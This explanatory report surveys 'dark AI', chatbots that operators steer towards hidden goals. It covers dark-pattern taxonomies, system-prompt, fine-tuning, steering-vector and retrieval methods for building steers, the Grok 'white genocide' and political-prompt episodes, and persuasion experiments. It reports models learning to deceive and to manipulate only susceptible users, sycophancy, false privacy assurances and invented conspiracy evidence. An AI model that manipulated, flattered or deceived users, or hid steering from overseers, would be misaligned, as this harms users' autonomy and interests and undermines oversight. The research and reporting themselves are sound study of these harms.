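# Dark AI: chatbots designed to steer their users' opinions and behaviour

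## What dark patterns are and how they apply to conversation

Dark AI is a loose label for a chatbot that its maker or operator has deliberately set up to steer users towards a goal the users do not know about. The operator is whoever controls a deployed chatbot's instructions, training or interface, which may be the company that developed the underlying model or a business that builds a product on it. The goal may be commercial, such as selling a product or lengthening visits, or political, such as changing opinions on a law or a candidate. A simple example would be a shopping assistant that favours the retailer's own brand without telling users.

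The term "dark AI" has no settled definition. In computer security it more often means language models that criminals use to write malware or fraudulent messages, and some writers use it for harmful AI in general. Researchers who study steering by chatbots mostly use the terms "AI manipulation" or "dark patterns" instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface for exposing manipulative tactics to users, defines AI manipulation as an AI system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user. This report uses "dark AI" in nearly the same sense, but only for systems that somebody deliberately gave the hidden objective.

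### Dark patterns on web pages

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, proposed the term "dark patterns" in a blog post in July 2010. In *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) wrote that some bad design is careful work that uses a solid understanding of psychology to trick users into doing things they would not otherwise have done, though most comes from laziness or error. His examples included low-cost airlines that add insurance to a customer's basket without being asked, and mailing systems that demand a long-forgotten password from anyone who wants to unsubscribe. He was interested in the techniques of above-board companies rather than outright scams.

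Brignull's website, now called deceptive.design, lists eighteen such patterns. "Preselection" means presenting an option already chosen for the user, as with the airline insurance. "Confirmshaming" means manipulating people's emotions to get them to do something they would not otherwise have done. The site's definition now covers AI systems as well as apps and websites.

Amazon's subscription service, Prime, was a well-documented example of a subscription made hard to cancel. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued Amazon in June 2023, and the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) describes the cancellation process page by page. Subscribers had to find the membership menu and press "End Membership", which opened a three-page sequence instead of cancelling the membership. Amazon called the sequence "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan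 War. Page one showed subscribers which Prime services they had used, with links to use more, all of which led out of the cancellation process. Page two offered other payment plans. Page three had five options, and only the last, "End Now", cancelled the membership at once. Cancelling took at least six clicks on a computer and eight on a phone, whereas joining, as Quartz reported, took one or two.

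Amazon simplified the process for at least some subscribers shortly before the FTC sued. The case ended in September 2025 with a settlement that the FTC put at $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds. The settlement also bars Amazon from using a sign-up button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The button was a mild form of confirmshaming, because customers who declined Prime had to say they were turning down something free.

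In experiments by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, subtle dark patterns more than doubled the likelihood that people would sign up for a dubious service, without the distrust and backlash that aggressive ones provoked. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which reviews this work, adds that people often didn't notice the subtle manipulations. This matters for chatbots because it is easier to manipulate people subtly with a sentence than with a button.

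### What changes when the interface is a conversation

The FTC could attach Amazon's pages to its complaint as exhibits and count the clicks. Steering by a chatbot is much harder to document, because the chatbot composes each reply for the person who asked. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations. Any steering would be in the choice of words, the order of the facts and what the reply leaves out.

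It takes very little to bias a chatbot's reply. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools that warn users about manipulative replies, used scripted conversations in which a chatbot helps plan a trip. To create a brand bias, the researchers instructed the model to describe a favoured option warmly in two or three sentences, as "a boutique gem", and to give the alternative "exactly one plain sentence" without detail or enthusiasm. Neither description has to be false. Both options remain on offer, and a user who had never seen them described evenly would have nothing to compare the reply with.

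A chatbot may also answer the same question differently the next day, so a balanced answer then would prove little about what an earlier user read. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) warns that its screenshots show how a pattern can appear and that readers should not expect to reproduce them exactly. An investigator would need a large sample of conversations, or to see the instructions behind them.

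A chatbot can also adapt to the user. Amazon's third page had the same five buttons whatever the subscriber thought of the second, but a chatbot can answer an objection and build its next reply on what the user has just disclosed.

Finally, a chatbot's steering is harder to trace to an author. Somebody at Amazon laid out the "Iliad" pages, but a chatbot's reply depends on the training text, later rounds of training, the user's message and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the conversation begins. Shi and colleagues call this authorship "diffuse". Developers still have some control. As Joshi and colleagues point out, they can tune a model to prolong conversations, to adopt a deferential or friendly tone, or to favour certain products.

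### A taxonomy of 37 chatbot patterns

In May 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, published a report by Joshi and colleagues that tries to extend the older catalogue of dark patterns to chatbots. It covers both general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and "companion" apps such as Replika. The researchers collected the dark patterns that earlier work had named in other technologies, from shopping sites to games and robots, and kept those that could apply to a chatbot. They then worked out how each might appear in conversation, looked for examples in existing products and sorted the results into five groups. The resulting list describes which dark patterns are possible in chatbots, but does not measure how common they are.

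The group the researchers call data and memory exploitation has nine patterns, all ways of getting or keeping more information than users mean to give. One of them, "Just Between You and Us", is implying that a conversation is private when it is not. When the researchers sent Meta's chatbot a message about wanting to tell a secret, it answered "your secret's safe with me" and, when pressed, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Staff at chatbot companies may read chat logs for moderation, research and product development.

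Informationally misleading design includes eight patterns. The closest to steering opinion is "Selective Framing", which stresses some information and plays down or omits the rest. The group also includes older interface tricks that appear around the conversation. For example, ChatGPT may show a pop-up suggesting a break after a long session. The "Keep chatting" button is large and black, while the exit is small plain text reading "This was helpful", which is hard to recognise as an exit.

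Four patterns concern engagement, the time and attention a product takes up. Joshi and colleagues liken the teaser to infinite scroll in social media feeds. In their example, ChatGPT held back a piece of information and ended its reply with "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", so the user had to send another message to get it.

The report lists seven patterns under false social and emotional connection, including confirmshaming. Cute AI, a companion app, showed a departing user a plea to stay and chat and not to "leave cruelly". While Amazon's button made refusal look foolish, this plea makes it look unkind to a character the user may have talked to for months. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a separate class for such designs, "relationship-based deceptive patterns".

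The remaining nine patterns are about money. In a "Bait and Switch", Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user tried to open them and could not, the companion itself made the sales pitch, replying "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together".

The evidence for the listed patterns is uneven. Joshi and colleagues include companies timing advertisements to users' low moments, though they say they have no evidence of this, and chatbots demanding payment to preserve a user's stored memories, which they say nobody has yet observed. Some of the observed cases are debatable. When a user asked about furniture, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the dimensions of the room, which the researchers classify as "Privacy Zuckering", or getting people to share more than they intended. Anyone giving advice about furniture would want those dimensions, and the researchers concede that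 such questions can be helpful.

The taxonomy also includes practices that are not Dark AI, such as a banner that nags users to buy the premium version, which is annoying but has an obvious purpose. The entries most relevant to hidden steering are selective framing, disguised advertising and what the report calls "Emotional Manipulation through Hyper-personalization", which means tailoring persuasive techniques to what has worked on a particular user before.

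### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Much of the disagreement over cases like the furniture question is about what kind of influence is involved. Suppose a user with some savings asks a chatbot whether to start investing, without knowing that the operator earns a fee whenever a user opens an account with one particular fund.

*Persuasion*, broadly, is any attempt to change what a person believes or does. Open persuasion gives reasons that the person can examine. The chatbot might argue that inflation eats into cash, that broad funds have tended to grow over decades, and that the user should first set some money aside for emergencies. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), people being persuaded are generally aware that someone is trying to change their minds. Persuasion need not be purely rational. Graphic pictures of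 the dangers of smoking give most people no new information, but they are not obviously manipulative.

*Nudging* changes how options are arranged but leaves all of them open. The usual example, which the Dutch consumer authority ACM (2023) also gives, is a retirement savings plan that enrols people by default, so that those who do nothing still save. Our chatbot would be nudging if it offered a ready-made plan with a monthly contribution already filled in, which the user could change. Critics have long objected that nudges can be manipulative too.

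*Deception* is an attempt to make someone believe something false. The chatbot deceives the user if it says the fund has never had a bad year when the fund lost a fifth of its value last year. Quoting only the three best years might also be deception, since true statements can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about recent crashes.

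*Manipulation* bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, often covertly. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of it, because manipulation does not require a false belief. Suppose the user mentions friends who have all bought homes. The chatbot could bring up the fear of falling behind each time it is about to mention the fund. The friends do have homes and the fund exists, but the user is now deciding out of anxiety instead of comparing risks and returns.

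*Coercion* leaves a person only one acceptable option. A chatbot that threatened to erase the user's saved budgets unless they opened an account would be coercing them. The user would understand the situation and might rationally give in. Coercion differs from manipulation in that it leaves the person's reasoning intact.

The undisclosed fee does not fit neatly into these distinctions. The chatbot could use only sound, checkable arguments for investing and still name that fund because the fund pays. Each sentence would pass as open persuasion, but the purpose of the conversation would stay hidden. Dark AI can therefore work through sound arguments, and a search for tricks in any single reply would miss it.

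### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues set out four axes along which existing definitions of manipulation differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and show that each is difficult to use. They do not settle on a definition.

An AI system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest finding incentives by drawing a diagram of causes. Suppose the operator trains the investing chatbot with a reward for each new account. The chatbot's reply affects what the user believes about the fund, the belief affects whether the user opens an account, and the account raises the reward. This path from reply to reward runs through the user's belief, so the chatbot has an incentive to change that belief. It may still never do so, because training does not always discover every tactic that would raise the reward.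 A model can also manipulate without such an incentive if it learned to do so from novels and web pages in its training text.

*Intent*, on this account, is the system's own, not the designer's. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this definition does not imply that the system has a mind or moral status, and that it does not excuse designers. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the terms of the European law, uses the same notion to separate systematic manipulation from accident. Persistence would be one sign of intent. If the user objects to the fund's charges and the chatbot cites its past returns, then answers the next objection by citing its convenience, and always comes back to the same fund, chance is an unlikely explanation. However, there is no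 agreed test for intent, and the objectives inside a language model are hard to identify.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure because asking participants whether a chatbot tried to sway them may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless lean towards making it a requirement for manipulation. They argue that when people know about an influence, it is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they do not.

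This seems too simple. Everyone who declined Prime could read the words on the button and choose either option, but the wording was still meant to influence them. Joshi and colleagues hold that dark patterns can shape people's decisions even when they know they are talking to a chatbot, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* also warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. Part of the difficulty is that "covert" may refer to the tactic or to the purpose. The purpose matters for Dark AI, because the investing user sees every word of the reply but doesn't know about the fee.

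Carroll and colleagues quote a definition of *harm* under which an action harms a person who would, on balance, have been better off without it. Whether a chatbot has harmed a user then depends on what would have happened otherwise. A user who ends up in the sponsored fund may do better than if they had kept their money in cash, but worse than in a cheaper fund that the chatbot never mentioned. Some researchers avoid this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. But a program that chooses mathematics exercises is meant to change what pupils believe, and few people would call that manipulation. Hidden steering also arguably does some harm even when the result is good, because it takes a decision away from the user.

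### The dispute over intent

Writers also disagree about whether a dark pattern must be intentional. Brignull considered intent essential because it distinguished a dark pattern from a mistake. Luguri and Strahilevitz likewise define dark patterns as the work of designers who "knowingly confuse users", make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into acting. Susser and colleagues, in an influential philosophical account, treat intention as part of manipulation. Such definitions limit the term to conduct for which someone can be held responsible.

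Definitions that require intent fit language models badly. Developers commonly train a model on people's ratings of its replies. Raters tend to like praise and agreement, so the model may learn to flatter, a tendency known as sycophancy, without anyone intending it. Shi and colleagues therefore define the dark patterns of language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent". Joshi and colleagues also define them from the user's perspective and include unintended patterns. *DarkBench* (2025), a benchmark for such behaviour, requires only that a practice manipulate users against their intention, "often" for profit.

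There are good reasons to take this wider view. If a chatbot flatters someone into a bad investment, they lose the same amount of money whether or not anyone planned the flattery. Outsiders can rarely prove what a company intended, so a definition that requires proof of intent rewards companies for keeping their training methods secret. Joshi and colleagues add that the patterns differ between platforms, which suggests that they result from design choices even when no one chose the particular behaviour.

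The drawback is that unintended failures end up in the same category as paid-for steering. The CDT taxonomy includes hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, and these usually benefit nobody. Unintended failures and deliberate steering also need different remedies. A developer who never wanted a flattering model has good reason to retrain it, but an operator who wants users to invest in a particular fund will restore the steering if it is removed. Deliberate steering should also leave evidence that an accident does not, such as an instruction, a training target or a contract with an advertiser.

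A dark pattern that arose by accident becomes a design choice when a company notices that it is profitable and knowingly keeps it. The philosopher Marcia Baron has argued that people can manipulate others without being aware of it, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about the means. The FTC made a more serious allegation against Amazon, that its executives slowed or even undid changes they knew would reduce unwanted Prime sign-ups, because those changes would also hurt the company's results.

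In this report, dark AI means deliberate steering, including patterns that an operator has knowingly left in place. Experiments on either deliberate or unplanned steering can inform judgements about both, because a one-sided description probably affects its reader in much the same way whether an advertiser paid for it or training produced it by accident.

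## How an operator builds a steer into a chatbot

An operator can steer a chatbot through its system prompt, its training, its internal activations, the sources it retrieves, or the interface around the conversation. Few operators control all five. A company that rents a model from a large developer can write the system prompt, choose which documents the model searches, and design the interface, and it can sometimes pay for extra training. Only operators who run the model themselves can alter its activations, which limits that method to developers and people using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

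### The system prompt

An operator writes the system prompt in ordinary language and can change it with immediate effect, without retraining the model. The prompt can affect which topics come up, which sources the model relies on and how favourably it describes an option. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, says that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

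To keep a steer discreet, an operator has to set conditions for its use. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) told a chatbot to argue about universal basic income only where the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per relevant session. A second model classified each insertion as natural or forced. If the closing paragraph contained a forced one, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

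Users don't normally see the system prompt, but it is the easiest of the five points to expose. Employees can read it, the chatbot may repeat it on request, and a website can leak it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, lets users choose among several characters, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that xAI's website was exposing their instructions. The instructions for one character were to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that a secret global cabal controls the world. Someone who chooses a conspiracy-theorist character presumably expects to hear conspiracy theories, but may not expect that the model has been instructed to make them believe the theories.

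A user may override the operator's system prompt by asking for a different style or a balanced answer, because the user's messages also reach the model as text. The model may also apply an instruction in the system prompt far too widely, as Grok did.

### Grok and "white genocide" in May 2025

Grok answers questions on X, Musk's social media platform, when users tag it in a post. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt. Grok then began answering questions about baseball, taxes and the renaming of a streaming service with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who grew up there, had often made similar claims, and that week the Trump administration had brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. There is no evidence that South Africa has organised or sponsored killings of white farmers, as Czopek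 points out.

Users noticed because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?" The reply began with the claim of white genocide. Golbeck told Newsday (2025) that chatbot answers usually vary, but these kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and that it appeared much more often than intended.

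When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI", according to SpaceDaily. This reply is weaker evidence than it seems because, although a model can accurately repeat its system prompt, which is part of its input, it can also make up a plausible account of its own behaviour.

Better evidence came late on Thursday from xAI, which said that an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against the company's internal policies. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

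xAI confirms that someone at the company changed the prompt to get a particular political reply. Nobody has shown that Musk or xAI's management ordered the change. The suspicion that they did rests on its timing and its match with Musk's opinions.

The steer was crude because it had no working limit on when it applied. It also changed the topic of Grok's replies more reliably than their conclusions. In the baseball reply that Czopek quotes, Grok called the claim "highly debated", gave the case for it, and then added that South African courts and officials had described the narrative as "imagined" and farm attacks as part of general crime. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot, because a user asking about South Africa expects to read about it. Well-targeted steers are hard to spot in general, so the public record of political steering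 consists largely of attempts that misfired.

### Other political steering by owners and governments

Users had found a narrower instruction three months earlier, in February 2025. When they asked Grok who spread the most misinformation, the reasoning it displayed before answering mentioned an order to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change, blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and said that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change. Without the displayed reasoning, users would have seen only an ordinary-looking answer that left out Musk and Trump.

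Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI openly changed Grok's instructions, telling it to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said instead that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and only predict the next word. Either way, a general instruction about tone had effects that xAI apologised for.

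The New York Times measured the effect of such edits. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt. Under the July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Between the two prompts, Musk had publicly accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" on this subject and promised a fix.

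By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third, mainly on social issues such as abortion, had moved left, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. The Times also tested a version that xAI sold to businesses without these editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This is strong evidence that the prompts, not only the underlying model, produced the slant in the version on X. The shift to the left on some questions suggests that an owner cannot set every answer with a few general sentences.

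Musk also intervened over single answers. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then became low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. Both his intention and the changed answer are on record. It is less clear that this counts as Dark AI, since Musk complained in public and xAI was by then publishing its prompts on GitHub, though a user who followed neither would not know about the steer.

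Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that the Post later tested the models behind several chatbots and found that all of them, including Grok, leaned left. Later results therefore do not show a steady shift to the right. It is also not possible to tell from such a lean alone whether anyone intended it.

Governments have a more direct interest in political answers than most companies do. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, journalists found that its chatbot refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and gave the government's position on Taiwan. The rule is public, but users can't tell from a refusal that a law lies behind it. In the United States, Trump signed an executive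 order saying that chatbots must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and Jewish World Review reports fears among Democrats that it could tilt chatbots to the right. The order is evidence that a government tried to influence political answers, but not that any answer changed.

### Fine-tuning and the choice of reward

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. In the simplest form, the operator trains the model to imitate example conversations. The operator of the investing chatbot in the previous section could supply thousands of conversations that present the sponsored fund favourably. The model would then tend to favour the fund without being instructed to.

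A steer trained into the model is much harder for outsiders to see than one in a system prompt. Published instructions would look harmless, and nobody can find a preference for one fund by reading billions of parameters. Outsiders can compare the model's behaviour with that of an earlier version, if they still have access to one.

Training on examples fails when they include things the operator didn't want the model to learn. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. A model trained on unchecked replies could learn the falsehoods as well as the willingness to be politically incorrect.

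The other common method is to train the model with a reward. The model writes replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score might be based on a thumbs-up, the length of the visit or a completed purchase. Nobody has to specify a tactic, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small open-weight models on ratings from simulated users. The settings included therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions. Although nobody told the models to manipulate, some learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to encourage a harmful habit, because the simulated users rated these replies highly.

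In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulative replies. The models learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving acceptably towards nearly everyone else. A random sample of a hundred conversations would have included about two manipulative ones. The researchers also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful replies. These measures helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

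The users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn to manipulate users through training when users reward it, but not how many real users would do so. A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered people excessively. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

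*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial of chatbots that sought a relationship with the user. Early ratings overstated how engaging people would find these chatbots later. Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, so they may train for an appeal that wears off.

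An operator that knows training on approval or visit length can produce manipulation could choose one of those rewards on purpose and leave out the safeguards. If the investing chatbot were rewarded for new accounts, its operator would never have to mention fear, flattery or selective quotation to anyone, and the internal documents would contain only an ordinary business target.

It also matters how long the operator counts the reward for. Carroll and colleagues note that a system cannot addict someone in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps has more chances to change them. An operator who wanted daily visits would therefore do better to reward the chatbot for users returning over several weeks than for one pleasant reply. This is harder to train, because many things besides the chatbot affect whether a person comes back.

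### Changing the model's activations

An operator can also change the model's calculations while it is writing, without changing its parameters. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of text, roughly a word or part of one, as a list of numbers called an activation. In a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, the list has 4,096 numbers. Some directions in this space of numbers correspond to recognisable traits, such as warmth or a readiness to refuse.

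To find such a direction, researchers can collect replies that show a trait strongly and replies that show it weakly, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, a list of numbers as long as the activation. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) used this method in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*. Kirk and colleagues instead trained their vector on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

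Whoever runs the model then applies this formula at a chosen layer:

new activation = old activation + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength and direction of the push. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (2.0, 5.0), and the steering vector were (0.4, −0.2). With λ = 1, the new activation is (2.4, 4.8). With λ = 0.5, it moves half as far, to (2.2, 4.9). With λ = −1, it moves the opposite way, to (1.6, 5.2), and with λ = 0 it doesn't change. The later layers use the altered numbers, so the trait affects the reply without any instruction in the text.

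Researchers value the method because they can increase λ in equal steps, whereas it is hard to say how much warmer "very friendly" is than "friendly". Doubling λ doubles the change to the activations, but not necessarily the effect on the reply, so Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate conversations at different settings. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed about as coherent. The researchers could then assign people to five versions of one chatbot, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, and compare the effects.

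The strength of the steer also barely changes when users push back. The researchers simulated users who asked the chatbot mid-conversation to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models whose manner was set by a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, whereas the steered model, at strong settings, moved by less than 0.25. In an experiment, this keeps participants from altering the treatment they receive. In a commercial product, it would mean that a user who asked the chatbot to stop being so friendly might see no change.

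Users cannot see a steering vector, and extracting the system prompt would not reveal it. Outsiders could detect it by inspecting the running model, which companies seldom allow.

The method fails when the steering is too strong or changes traits other than the intended one. Chia and colleagues found that a multiplier of 2 on single traits could make replies incoherent, and that steering several traits at once risked making this worse. They reduced the problem by keeping only the part of each vector that lay within the model's usual range of activations. Kirk and colleagues kept λ between −1 and 1, where scores on most standard tests stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's. But increasing relationship-seeking also increased sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5.

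Both projects were research on harmful effects, and there is no public case of a company using steering vectors on unwitting customers.

### The sources a model retrieves

Many chatbots search the web or a private collection of documents before they answer, and add the passages they find to the model's input. An operator can choose which sites the search covers, how it ranks them and which publishers it trusts. These choices will change the chatbot's answers even if the model and system prompt stay the same. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested how far outside arguments move models' positions on controversial issues, and found that an authoritative source can easily sway them.

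Slanted search results can shift a user's attitudes. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, researchers randomly assigned people to use an AI whose search results either favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. They also varied how much the AI flattered the user. The slant of the results had a strong effect on attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both.

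Retrieval looks more transparent than it is. Chatbots often list their sources, which lets users check a quotation, but the list doesn't include the pages that the search ranked too low to use. An operator who steers a chatbot through retrieval can also lose control of the steer, because the open web changes and outsiders can publish pages designed to influence the model.

A test before the 2026 US midterm elections shows how hard it is to tell a retrieval effect from a deliberate steer. On 21 October the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, three times per race, and told them not to hedge. The models could search the web. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate, or 97%. Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038, or 92%.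 Both models also refused hundreds of times.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while the OpenAI model relied on Wikipedia and on outlets with OpenAI content partnerships. A licensing deal might therefore tilt political advice even if no one at the company has a political aim. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. This suggests that search was a cause of Grok's choices, but the test also changed the question.

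Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Convovo also found extra instructions, invisible to the person asking, in some of Grok's requests. Operators routinely add hidden instructions for harmless reasons, so their presence doesn't prove a political purpose. But it does mean outsiders can't be sure that a published system prompt contains all of the text the model receives. The results also don't describe everyday use, because the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. The test establishes a partisan pattern in forced answers, but any claim that either company ordered it remains an allegation.

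Grok had earlier shown a slant in its searches that apparently nobody had asked for. In *Grok*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 in July 2025 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict, then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt or the search tool's description. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

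Willison guessed that the model had inferred from its identity as xAI's product that its owner's opinions were relevant. xAI later gave a similar explanation and added an instruction to answer independently of Musk's and the company's stated beliefs. A secret instruction from a loyal employee might have produced the same visible behaviour, but if xAI's account is right, it happened because xAI had left the model's identity vague and the model filled in the rest.

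### The surrounding interface

An operator can use the interface to start conversations on a chosen subject. Suggested questions, news digests and notifications can put the subject in front of users who would not have raised it, and paid placements can do the same for a product. Without these prompts, the operator may have to wait a long time for the subject to come up. Velez and colleagues found that after five weeks only a third of the people assigned to their persuasive chatbot had encountered its message about basic income. They then put an economics story in the platform's daily digest and added conversation starters on economic subjects. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% had encountered the message.

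Anyone can see a suggested question, but its purpose may not be apparent. Velez and colleagues showed everyone the same story and suggested questions, including people whose chatbot had no hidden instruction. An outsider inspecting the home screen would have seen an ordinary prompt to talk about the economy. The steer began only when a user accepted the suggestion and reached a model with a hidden instruction about what to say next.

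## Changing a belief within one conversation

The operator of a chatbot with a hidden instruction still needs its replies to change the user's mind. To test whether replies can do this, researchers ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. The difference between the two ratings is called the belief shift. Many experiments also have a control group that skips the persuasive conversation, because some people change their answers even without it.

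*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes one such conversation. An American participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", supposedly chemical trails in the sky, to control behaviour. The researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue that this was true, and it endorsed the theory and supplied invented evidence. The participant began with a tentative worry but came to write that "we need to stand up to people in power", and ended the conversation 99% confident. This was an extreme case; the average rise in that experiment was about 12 points.

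### Large numbers of facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes these conversations persuasive. Their three experiments, also published in *Science*, involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 707 political issues and 19 models. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured final agreement on a 100-point scale and calculated the effect by subtracting the control group's average from the average for people who had talked to a persuasive model. An effect of 10 points means that the people who talked to the model ended up, on average, 10 points closer to its side than the control group, not that 10% of them changed sides.

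Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%.

The researchers also randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, or use "deep canvassing", a doorstep technique in which the canvasser draws out the other person's views before arguing. The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction and less for moral appeals and deep canvassing.

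Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a rise in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. However, the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. Telling a model to use evidence may also change its tone or the order of its arguments, and changes such as these may explain part of the association.

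An experiment on voters by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in Nature, also found that facts were persuasive. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that, before the 2024 election, 2,306 US citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and then talked to a model that argued for one of them. The model had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris model had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. This was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections.

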